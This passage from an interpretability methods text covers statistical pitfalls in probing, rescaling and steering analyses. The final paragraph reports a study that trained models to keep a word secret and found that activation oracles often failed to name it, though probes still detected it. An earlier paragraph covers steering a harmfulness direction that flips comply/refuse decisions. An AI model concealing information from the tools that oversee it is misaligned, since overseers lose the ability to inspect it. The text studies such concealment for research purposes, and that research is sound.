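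Several rows can apply at once, as the first and third do in the audit. "Different direction" is the least certain reading because it depends on ruling out the others. For example, a change in the correlations between coordinates could also remain after every rescaling in the table.

### The danger of choosing a favourable remedy

An analyst could keep trying different remedies until one gives the desired answer. If six remedies each had an independent 5% chance of a false finding, the chance of at least one false finding would be 26%. Remedies applied to the same data aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still above 5%.

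Selecting neurons and measuring their selectivity on the same data can inflate the results. Wu and colleagues looked for the single neurons that responded most selectively to a concept. The best neurons separated the concept from others with a d′ of about 6 on the data used to pick them. On new data, d′ fell to about 2, and several concepts did worse than the pseudo-concepts used as a null.

Researchers can answer this objection by choosing the remedy before they look at the result and reporting the raw and rescaled comparisons together. Luo and colleagues fixed their tests, significance levels and numbers of draws in advance and kept every failed run. They measured the cosines of the null directions only afterwards, labelled that analysis post hoc and did not change their original negative verdict.

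A remedy chosen in advance can still be wrong, for example if the analyst divides by the norm when an offset caused the difference. The analyst can reduce this risk by choosing the remedy on separate data, as Wu and colleagues did for their steering layer and strength, or by fixing a rule, such as standardizing whenever one coordinate accounts for more than 5% of the variance. If two remedies fixed in advance give different results, the conclusion depends on the choice of scale, and the analyst should report both results.

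A raw difference between layers can come mostly from activation size, as it did in one of Reblitz-Richardson's papers. The paper reported that a measure of representation fragility differed between late and early layers by a factor of 7 to 15. Correcting for activation size reduced the factor to about 2. Reblitz-Richardson doesn't claim that even this remaining difference is real, because the correction leaves the shape of the covariance unchanged. The error was noticed only when the paper was reread after publication.

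### Whether the model uses the shared direction

All these tests concern what a linear probe can detect. Even if two contexts share a direction, the model may use it in only one of them or in neither. Finding out whether the model uses it requires changing the activations and observing the output.

Cho and colleagues added their correctness direction to the activations of Qwen2-7B as it answered TruthfulQA questions. Going from the strongest negative to the strongest positive coefficient lowered the error rate from 61% to 52%, while a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. Deleting the direction reduced detection of correct answers to chance, but that shows only that the detector depends on it. They didn't test whether the direction affects answers in the same way on other datasets.

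To test whether a model uses the same direction in two contexts, an analyst could add the direction from context A to activations in context B and compare the effect with that of B's own direction. This test needs random directions of the same length as a control. Reblitz-Richardson found that steering Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along a harmfulness direction reversed 23% of its decisions to comply or refuse. In a later test that included 20 random directions of equal length, the harmfulness direction reversed no decisions, while the random directions reversed many that had been close to even. The number of reversals was therefore a poor measure of whether the model used the harmfulness direction.

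A concept can also stay readable in a model that fails to report it. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) studied activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. They trained copies of Qwen3-8B to keep a word such as "leaf" secret. In one setting, an oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time, but oracles trained on a model with the same secret named it only 35% of the time. Linear probes could still detect the word in the activations of the oracles that failed to name it.
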